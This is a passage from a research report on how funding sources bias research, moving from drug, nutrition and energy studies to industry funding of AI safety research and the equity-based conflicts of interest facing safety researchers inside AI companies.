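Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this problem by comparing only trials of the same pair of drugs. She assembled 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She counted a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial, had ties to an author, or had supplied the data on its website. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

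Her trials of paroxetine, another antidepressant, show how the calculation works. When the company behind paroxetine was involved, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31 percent on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the company, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a gap of 2 points. Subtracting the placebo result removes the effect of anything that helped both groups equally. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two gaps, or 14 points.

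To combine all the drugs, Oostrom estimated this equation:

y = α + β × Sponsor + γ × X + G + ε

Here y is a drug's efficacy in one trial, measured against the placebo if there was one and otherwise usually against the least effective drug. Sponsor equals 1 if the drug's own company was involved and 0 if not. X covers the rating scale and the period of publication, α is a constant and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The most important term, G, gives each drug a separate baseline for each drug or placebo it was tested against. As a result, β compares trials with and without the company's involvement only within the same pairing, such as paroxetine against a placebo.

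Sponsorship raised a drug's measured effectiveness by an estimated 0.17 standard deviations. The average advantage of a drug in these trials was 0.35 standard deviations, so sponsorship made a drug look 49 percent more effective.

Oostrom's estimate is much better evidence of cause and effect than the pooled risk ratio. She confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, which would both inflate a simple comparison. Neither can inflate her estimate, because she compares the same drug and rival under different sponsors. She also considered whether companies run their trials at a more favorable stage in a drug's life. Limiting the sample to trials published after approval reduced the estimate by 15 percent, and adjusting for dose, trial length and type of patient barely changed it.

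As one would expect from the incentives, the effect was also larger when companies with opposite interests tested the same pair. It was 83 percent when every trial had industry funding but the sponsors differed, and 39 percent when she compared industry-funded trials with unsponsored ones.

Sponsors were not assigned at random, so the trials could differ in ways that the data don't record, such as how closely staff monitored patients. There were also too few antipsychotic trials to show a significant effect alone. Still, if the outcome depended only on the drugs, it should not have changed with the sponsor.

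Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 percent had results in Oostrom's sample. She used the 77 unpublished trials she could obtain as a guide to the missing ones and estimated, in what she describes as a back-of-the-envelope exercise, that publishing every trial would remove between half and nine-tenths of the effect. Her best estimate is that observable trial design explains 4 percent of the effect, but the uncertainty is large enough to allow 45 percent.

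The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration probably helped, but the decline can't be attributed to it alone, because a US law on reporting results followed in 2007 and publication norms were also changing.

### Food and drink

Studies in nutrition research are less uniform and have smaller samples. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. Two researchers judged the conclusions without knowing who had funded the work, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. The third worked at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a nonprofit that campaigns against sugary drinks, so this separation also guarded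 against bias from the team's own interests.

Only 111 of the articles declared any funding. The main comparison used 76 of them, 24 with only industry funding and 52 with no industry funding (Katan, 2007, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*). After adjustment for factors such as year, type of drink and authors' own conflicts of interest, the industry-funded articles had 6.2 times the odds of a favourable or neutral conclusion. Leaving out the neutral articles raised the odds ratio to 7.6 (confidence interval 1.3 to 45.7). Among experiments in which people consumed a drink or researchers exposed human tissue to one, none of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 with no industry funding.

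The articles varied too much for Lesser and colleagues to compare their quality, so they couldn't tell how the bias arose. Like Bero and Grundy, they argue that a sponsor's interest, unlike personal commitments, pushes steadily in one direction. They cite a study of clinical trials in which authors' financial interests, but not their other interests, predicted the conclusions.

The pooled evidence is weaker. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) combined eight reports covering 340 studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely as others to reach favourable conclusions, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.72) just includes no effect. Two other reports found no association between sponsorship and statistically significant results.

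The pooled estimate of 1.31 is almost identical to the 1.34 for conclusions in drug and device studies. The main difference is that nutrition researchers have less data, so it would be a mistake to read this as a failed replication. However, the pooled estimate makes it unwise to quote the odds ratio of 7.6 as typical of the field.

Very small samples can produce even more striking numbers. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews with sweetener industry sponsors had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors, a risk ratio of about 17. If one fewer sponsored review had been favourable, the ratio would have been 11.5.

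### The sugar documents

Internal records can reveal what a sponsor wanted, which a count of published conclusions can't. The best-known example in nutrition involves a review of the dietary causes of heart disease that Harvard scientists published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the 1960s. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016) reports that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, sponsored the review, which blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar.

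Cristin Kearns discovered the documents and analysed more than 340 of them with colleagues. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* reports that John Hickson of the foundation approached the Harvard nutritionist Mark Hegsted in July 1965, just after articles linking sugar to heart disease had appeared. Hickson agreed to pay $6,500 (about $48,000 in 2016 money) for a review and sent at least five articles that threatened the industry, apparently so that the reviewers would criticise them. UCSF's *sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016) reports that the foundation also set the review's objective and received drafts. After reading the final draft, an official told one of the scientists that it was "quite what we had in mind". The published version mentioned neither the foundation's money nor its role.

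Kearns and her colleagues found no direct evidence that the industry wrote or changed the manuscript, according to a statement quoted in Mother Jones' *The Sugar Industry Hid Shocking Documents for 40 Years* (2016). The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed the popular version of the story. They used archives and oral history to argue that there was no "smoking gun" and little evidence of a conspiracy to derail dietary policy, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). In *The sugar industry’s influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied that the two historians had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

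The sponsor's payment and instructions to the Harvard group, and the failure to disclose either, are hard to dispute. It is much less certain that they changed the review's conclusion, because the group may already have blamed fat, and a sponsor that picks a sympathetic reviewer has no need to edit the review. One review also cannot show how far the industry changed the course of nutrition science.

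### University energy centres

There is less evidence on energy, and it is more contested. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* describes a search of about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding, only seven of which discussed fossil fuels.

The main quantitative study, *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp collected reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They scored 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources, using VADER, a program that rates how positive a sentence is by applying fixed rules to its words.

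Almond and colleagues found that university centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables, and as positively about gas as the industry's own associations did. Centres that depended less on fossil fuel money favoured solar and hydro power over gas. The fossil-funded centres were more positive when they named their funders. Funding was hard to trace because only 23 percent of the reports from the centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford acknowledged any.

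*Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) rejects that study's main conclusion. Bordoff and Heal are both at Columbia, and Jason Bordoff belongs to its Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres the study classed as fossil-funded. This gives him a conflict of interest, but readers can check most of the objections themselves.

The first objection is that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas". Bordoff and Heal took 1,556 sentences about natural gas from the Columbia centre's reports and had ChatGPT judge the attitude to gas in each. VADER had rated 68 percent of them positive, but ChatGPT rated only 24 percent positive and 65 percent neutral. About a third were actually fragments of tables, references and page headers, and VADER had scored almost 80 percent of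 these as positive. The text VADER scored second-highest was a jumble of footnotes about Chinese gas imports.

This seriously undermines the measurement, although it doesn't prove that the centres are alike. The finding depends on the gap between centres, and some gap could remain even if VADER exaggerated approval everywhere. Bordoff and Heal ran their ChatGPT test on only one centre, so they can't show whether a gap would remain.

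Their second objection, about the comparison groups, is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about geopolitics and energy markets, including Russia's cuts to Europe's gas supply, while many of the centres without fossil money focus on climate change, so they would probably discuss gas differently whoever funded them. The study's results on oil also fit its argument poorly. The less fossil-funded centres wrote more favourably about oil, even though most oil and gas companies that support such centres earn far more from oil than from gas. The companies might care more about academic support for gas, which they have promoted as a cleaner fuel, but that explanation is a guess made after seeing the data.

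The finding about funders' names could also have an innocent explanation, because a sentence thanking a company for its generous support would score as positive.

Bordoff and Heal have since posted a longer paper, *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (September 2025), arguing that the analysis does not show that funding influenced the Columbia centre's research. The centre says its donations are general gifts that it may allocate as it likes. For now, a funding effect at energy centres seems plausible but unproven. A better test would follow Oostrom's example and compare what different centres wrote about the same question, such as the rate at which methane leaks from pipelines.

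### Sponsors and the choice of questions

All these comparisons include only studies that someone chose to conduct. The best summary of the evidence on how sponsors affect that choice is a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, which found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas in any field (described in University of Sydney, 2018).

Nineteen of these studies compared research topics under different sponsors and showed that industry tends to favour research on products and activities that can be sold. Seven used internal company documents to examine how industries had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten asked researchers about their experience and found that they generally knew a sponsor could influence their priorities, but that their views on industry's proper role tended to depend on whether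 industry funded them.

In an earlier analysis of projects with food industry sponsors, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40 percent concerned physical inactivity and 10 percent concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. That split is consistent with industrial distraction, such as Coca-Cola's support for research on inactivity. Lesser and colleagues also found that companies in their sample had paid for articles about drinks only when the results could affect their own business.

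A sponsor can also try to influence public research programmes. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, used internal documents to study the sugar industry's part in shaping a US government tooth decay programme launched in 1971.

Sponsors' influence on which questions researchers study is harder to measure than bias in results, because nobody knows what the researchers would have studied without the sponsor. Companies also have a legitimate reason to study what they sell, so an association between funding and topic is unsurprising. It does harm when no one else funds the neglected questions.

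### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Like a drug manufacturer, a frontier AI company that tests its own model has a product at stake and controls much of the data. Control of the data may be the most important similarity, since unpublished trials seem to account for most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drugs. AI safety has no established equivalent of the registries that let Oostrom count the unpublished trials.

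The company also chooses what to compare its product with. Drug companies often test against a placebo or a weak competitor. An AI company could similarly report that its new model refuses more dangerous requests than its previous one, without mentioning a rival's model that does better than both. The statement would be accurate and would pass most checks of the test's methods, so readers should ask what else the company could have compared its model with, as well as whether it ran the test properly.

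A major difference between AI safety research and drug trials is that AI safety research has no standard outcome measure. In the antidepressant trials, a patient responded to treatment if their score on a depression scale fell by at least half, normally after eight weeks. AI researchers have not agreed on when a model counts as deceptive or safe. This makes a funding effect harder to measure and may also make it larger. Sponsored drug and device studies were about 1.3 times as likely to favour the product, whereas review articles by authors with tobacco ties were seven times as likely to call passive smoking harmless. Review authors had far more freedom to interpret the evidence, but tobacco companies were also unusually determined to mislead the public, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, many AI safety reports involve at least as much interpretation as a review article, so the figure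 from drug and device studies could be too low for them.

AI also has few repeated trials. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so many groups can test it against the same rival. Companies replace AI models within months, often before several independent groups have run the same test. But a test of a model may take days instead of years, which makes it much easier to repeat. Researchers could copy Oostrom's design by finding cases in which two companies each ran the same safety test on both companies' models. If each company's model did better when that company ran the test, the difference would be a sponsorship effect. Outsiders could then repeat the test to see which company's results were more accurate.

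Unlike cigarette companies, which denied for decades that smoking was dangerous, AI companies publicly warn about their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Comparisons of technology firms with tobacco firms can therefore mislead. So can a simple count of "favourable" results, because a report that a model could help to build a weapon might frighten customers, but it might also advertise the model's power or support rules that burden smaller competitors.

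An AI company that warns about future systems still wants customers and regulators to believe that the model it sells today is safe, so the evidence on funding effects in drug research applies fairly directly to its tests of that model. That evidence is much less useful for assessing research on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because a company might gain from either answer and a nonprofit that campaigns on the danger has its own interest in the result. Anyone who measures funding effects in AI safety should code these two kinds of research separately and decide which result would suit each funder before reading the conclusions.

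## Company money in academic and nonprofit AI research

Comparing company-funded AI research with other AI research requires knowing which researchers have taken company money. A researcher may have received a grant, a student fellowship, part-time work or free computing power from a company, and her papers may mention only some of these.

### Grants, posts and sponsorship

Grants are the most visible form of support. In September 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million, with up to $1 million per project, for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that one criterion was "independence and credibility", meaning the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. Applications opened three weeks after OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, so the findings could affect that product. The criterion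 is welcome, but OpenAI still chose the subject, and researchers who hope for a second grant have to guess how candid they can be without hurting their chances.

In November OpenAI committed another $2 million to a research network on AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* states that research teams keep control of their conclusions and that negative and inconclusive results will be published. The promise about publication may be the more valuable, given the record of unpublished drug trials.

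Companies also pay experts to check what AI produces. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation announced $15 million in money and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research (EconoTimes (2026), *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research*). Other support is in kind, such as the computing power Nvidia promised British researchers and the free models OpenAI began offering in July to an initial 10,000 academics (Campbell (2026), *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*).

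The best information on posts and conferences is older. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes the Vector Institute in Toronto, which got about a third of its money from industry. Its faculty had included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. Google funded FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in each of its first three years. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent job at a large technology company, and four heads of AI at big banks took part in the remaining one.

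A sponsor's logo reveals little about any particular paper. Organisers have more influence, because they choose the speakers and topics.

### A safety fund and a testing institute

Companies sometimes pool their money. The AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023, has a little over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its first grants went to researchers the fund had approached. The grants were for work on evaluating advanced models, limited to models already in use, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

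The second round was an open competition. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that shared over $5 million in 2025. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, the company Faculty AI is automating tests for biosecurity risks, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can use computers. No project title mentions persuasion, medical advice or emotional dependence on chatbots. This is a clear case of a funder shaping the research agenda, but not necessarily a sinister one, because the fund exists to study risks to public safety from the most advanced models and many philanthropic donors have the same priorities.

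The fund's management is a bigger concern. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over. The fund lost the intermediary that had kept its grants at some distance from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reserves the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. The sums are small, however. In 2025 alone, FAR.AI, one of the 11 grant recipients, secured funding worth about three times the whole fund.

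Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and technology for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test the AI products children use. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, according to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). Common Sense Media (2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related" funders, alongside investors and family foundations, but does not give the amounts.

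Common Sense Media acknowledges on the institute's website that some of these funders make products it tests, and says that the institute alone controls its standards and published results. Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot join the institute's advisory board. When Hendrix asked about conflicts of interest, Bruce Reed, the nonprofit's head of AI, said that the companies have no say in the tests and that people can judge the institute by its record.

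Common Sense Media's ratings provide some reassurance. It rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", though companies linked to both products now fund the institute. It rated Google's Gemini for schools "high risk" and Grok "unacceptable risk", and neither Google nor Grok's maker is listed as a funder. These four ratings can't reveal a pattern, because the products differ. The organisation had also assessed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before the institute opened, so its future ratings will be better evidence. Ideally, a tester without company funding would rate the same products.

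### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla mainly compared large technology companies with cigarette makers. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They argued that funding academics could help either industry improve its public image, influence universities' decisions, shape scientists' research questions, and identify receptive academics whom it could use.

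For "The Grey Hoodie Project", Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies.

| Professors | Total | Funding known | Had company grant or award | Share of known | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
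| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The percentages depend heavily on the professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. Among professors with known funding, ethics researchers were no more likely than AI researchers in general to have company money. This suggests that companies were supporting AI research broadly rather than seeking out its critics.

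Abdalla and Abdalla also used a wider definition, which added student funding and any past job, including internships. By this definition, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories (97 percent) had a tie. That figure is probably too high, because a single internship is enough to show a tie, while ruling out a tie requires a complete CV. A safer minimum is 65 percent, or 32 of all 49 ethics researchers.

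They also found that 10 of 17 position pieces on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present tie. Later papers sometimes cite this as 59 percent of AI ethics papers in leading AI journals, although the sample was only 17 opinion pieces in two general science journals.

Abdalla and Abdalla had no internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco industry, so they do not claim that the companies intended to manipulate anyone. They concede that their analogy with tobacco is imperfect, and say they chose it partly because people's dislike of tobacco funding would make them examine technology funding more critically. Choosing an analogy for this reason may be effective persuasion, but it does not provide evidence. They make a stronger point with Google's response to criticism from the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit. Google questioned the group's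 work because it was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, and this was the same standard that Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to apply to Google.

### Who gets cited

Researchers have since turned from individual professors to large collections of papers. *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), is a standard reference for the argument that companies now have more computing power, data and skilled staff than universities. *The elephant in the room*, by Abdalla and six colleagues (2023), examines the presence of large technology companies in natural language processing research. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, most such studies infer company influence from where authors work. That paper instead looks for funders in the acknowledgements of the papers it studies.

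That study covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10 percent acknowledged industry funding. The annual share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. "Big Tech" in the title is misleading, because the researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry. A paper written entirely by company employees would count as unfunded if it acknowledged no funder.

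To measure attention, the researchers devised the Citation Preference Ratio:

CPR = C / E, where E = total citations × (papers in the group / all papers)

A group's citation ratio is the number of citations its papers received divided by the number they would have received if citations were spread evenly across all papers. For example, if industry funded 10 percent of papers and AI researchers made 1,000 citations, an even spread would give industry-funded papers 100 citations. If they received 120, their ratio would be 1.2. In the real data, the ratio for industry-funded papers passed 1 in 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the median citation counts of 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers funded by a public or nonprofit body, and 10 for papers that declared no funding.

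The medians are more useful than the study's headline comparison, in which 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of other funded papers and 2 percent of unfunded ones. Those figures come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so the cut-off for "highly cited" was different for every group. The correlation between funding and citations is also weak, at 0.133. Squaring it shows that funding accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in citations, not the 13 percent the researchers state.

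The other two findings are smaller still. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but publicly funded and unfunded papers showed an even larger skew towards their own groups. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 years for other funded papers and about 5 for unfunded ones. Neither result supports the idea that industry-funded research forms a closed literature. The data end in 2022, before most of the current AI boom, and leave out NeurIPS.

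*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) identified 1,919 papers written jointly by company and university researchers among 20,549 papers from two major conferences between 2010 and 2023. Academics led most of the collaborations, and the content of the joint papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers.

### What companies and universities study

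Those studies cover AI research in general. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison for safety in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

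Strauss and colleagues first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "risk" or "evaluation", which roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI language model to select the papers that were about safety and reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. They also used a model to assign each paper to one of eight categories, and they describe no human check of its choices.

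Many papers had authors at several institutions, so most of the results use fractional credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. On this basis, about one in six company papers concerned safety, compared with one in eight university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities, even though the data did not include an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

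The companies' safety papers increasingly covered alignment and model testing, which Strauss and colleagues regard as mostly "pre-deployment" work, done before the public uses a model. The companies published little on policy or on harms after release, and had largely left ethics and bias to universities. Some of this contrast comes from how the papers were categorized. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were classified as alignment, although users encounter sycophancy in finished products.

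Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for high-risk uses and problems across all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, after adjusting for authorship. The study's best-known figures, 4 percent for companies and 6 percent for universities, come from these counts.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
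|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between companies and universities. The other six topics make up about 3 percent of papers in each group, and companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did. Several of the universities have medical schools, which may explain part of the difference in medicine.

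The search was also crude. Its terms included "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient", so it must have missed some medical work. It also counted papers unrelated to risk, since only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones were about safety.

The evidence suggests that the whole field neglected these questions, companies somewhat more than universities. The universities' figure of 6 percent is tiny too, and it should have been much higher if commercial incentives were the main reason for the neglect. Many university researchers take company money, and three of the six universities were in Abdalla and Abdalla's sample, for example. That might explain why the gap between companies and universities is small, but only if the money influenced the professors' choice of topics, which nobody has shown.

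Strauss and colleagues blame ideology as well as commerce. They argue that concern about extinction from AI led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger, first in companies and then at university centres in Berkeley and Stanford. They can't separate the two causes with their data, because a researcher who fears extinction and one who wants to protect a product's reputation might both choose to study alignment rather than addictive chatbots.

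The researchers have interests in the subject. Their paper comes from the AI Disclosures Project and recommends that companies disclose more data. One author, Tim O'Reilly, is affiliated with O'Reilly Media, a publisher with a stake in the copyright questions that the paper calls neglected. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the work, and the McGovern Foundation also contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside the companies. These interests are relevant to the choice of which topics to call high-risk, but they don't affect the counts, which anyone can check.

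### Why their topics differ

Cost is probably one reason universities neglect research on persuasion and emotional dependence, which usually needs human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee had dropped a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. Academics therefore have a reason to avoid studies with human participants that has nothing to do with who funds them. Company grants like OpenAI's for research on teenagers could make the neglected work possible, but they also give the company a say in which studies are done.

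Social media research shows a similar split between topics. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that industry ties were especially common in work on why people share misinformation and uncommon in work on how the platforms operate. It could not establish that funding had changed what researchers chose to study.

Studies of AI research also measure which subjects and papers get attention. They find that company and university researchers publish on somewhat different subjects, and that other researchers cite company-funded papers more. None of these studies recorded whether a paper concluded that a model was safe or dangerous, so none could detect a funding effect like the one in tobacco reviews. Some researchers still suspect one. A policy manager whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies have business incentives to make their models look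 extremely robust. This describes a conflict of interest but doesn't show that it has changed a published result.

Companies can reply that it makes sense for them to concentrate on alignment, because academics can't easily test new methods of training the largest models without the models or the computing power. Some of the researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed also thought that companies' data and talent could greatly improve the field's evidence.

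The argument is much less convincing for harms after release. Only companies hold the usage records, so by the same reasoning they should publish more than anyone else on persuasion and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits and competition deters them. Privacy is another obstacle, although companies can partly overcome it. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, analyses conversations with the company's chatbot while protecting users' identities, but it left out business customers who reach the model through their own software.

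Companies may also do more of this research than the count suggests. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports companies issue with new models, and some of these reports discuss persuasion. Their data end in March 2025, and Bo and colleagues note a recent increase in large experiments on emotional reliance and sycophancy. Repeating the count with papers from 2026 would show whether the gap has closed, but it would still miss research that companies don't publish.

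## Salaries, equity and job security of safety researchers inside AI companies

Some unpublished AI safety research comes from AI companies' own safety teams. These researchers' pay depends partly on their company's share price, but for most of them, the risk of being dismissed is probably a stronger pressure than the value of their shares.

### How the pay works

Safety researchers at frontier AI companies typically earn a salary and receive equity, but good public figures for particular roles are scarce. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. When someone asked about his total pay in the comments on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, another commenter replied that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. This figure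 is a year old and comes from a single commenter.

Equity usually means stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date). Both normally vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. An employee who left 18 months into a four-year, $2 million grant would typically keep $750,000 and lose the rest.

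Vested shares can still be hard to sell. Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff mostly rely on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy some staff shares. After a listing, a lock-up stops insiders from selling for a set period.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offer price was $83, and the company itself received about $91.6 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes an unusually gradual lock-up. On the first day, directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, but not the founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares. More shares, including those of other investors, become available for sale on four dates between December 15 and February 2, and the rest follow in stages over the next year. Many employees will therefore have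 to remain exposed to the share price for months.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At the offer price, these are worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. A typical employee probably has much less, because people who joined early tend to hold far more. The total doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options, and it excludes shares they already own.

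The share price has moved a great deal since the listing. The table shows how the value of a holding worth $5 million at the offer price would have changed. The first two market prices come from MarketWatch, the next two from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

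| Moment | Share price | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $5.00 million |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $6.72 million |
| Close, November 20 | $88.30 | $5.32 million |
| Low, November 24 | $75.61 | $4.55 million |
| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | $4.93 million |
| Close, December 4 | $91.88 | $5.53 million |

The gross value of the staff's options and stock units fell by about $100 billion between the first trade and the low five days later. The share price rose by 11 percent on December 4 alone.

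### What one safety finding could cost

Suppose the researcher with $5 million in shares finds a fault that could delay a release. If the delay cut the share price by 10 percent, she would lose $500,000. But management will also consider many other things, so suppose her finding has a 1 percent chance of causing the delay. Her expected loss is then $5,000, about 1 percent of the $550,000 offer the commenter described.

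An executive with $1 billion in shares and a 30 percent chance of deciding the matter has an expected loss of $30 million, which is 6,000 times the researcher's $5,000. Relative to the value of their shares, the difference is smaller but still large, at 3 percent for the executive and 0.1 percent for the researcher. Equity therefore creates the strongest conflict of interest for senior people, who usually have both the largest holdings and the most influence over a release. A rule that took shares away only from junior testers would leave most of the problem in place.

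This calculation leaves out several things that could matter more to the researcher than $5,000. Her colleagues also own shares, and a 10 percent fall from the offer price would reduce the value of the staff's pool by about $23 billion. This could make her uncomfortable even if nobody threatened her. She may also have friends on the team that built the model, or think of herself as helping a responsible company succeed. As with the forensic experts, a sense of belonging to a side could bias her even if she had no financial stake in the answer.

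She could also lose her job. Suppose she has another $2 million in unvested shares, and pressing her case hard raises her chance of dismissal by one percentage point. That adds an expected loss of $20,000, four times the effect through the share price, before counting any lost salary. She might soon find an equally well-paid job, which would reduce the loss, but a reputation for being difficult could increase it.

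Some of the omitted factors would reduce the conflict of interest. A short delay might not affect the share price at all, and releasing a dangerous model could lower it far more than a delay would. A researcher who finds serious faults may also win respect and promotion if her company values that kind of work.

### Should people who judge safety hold equity?

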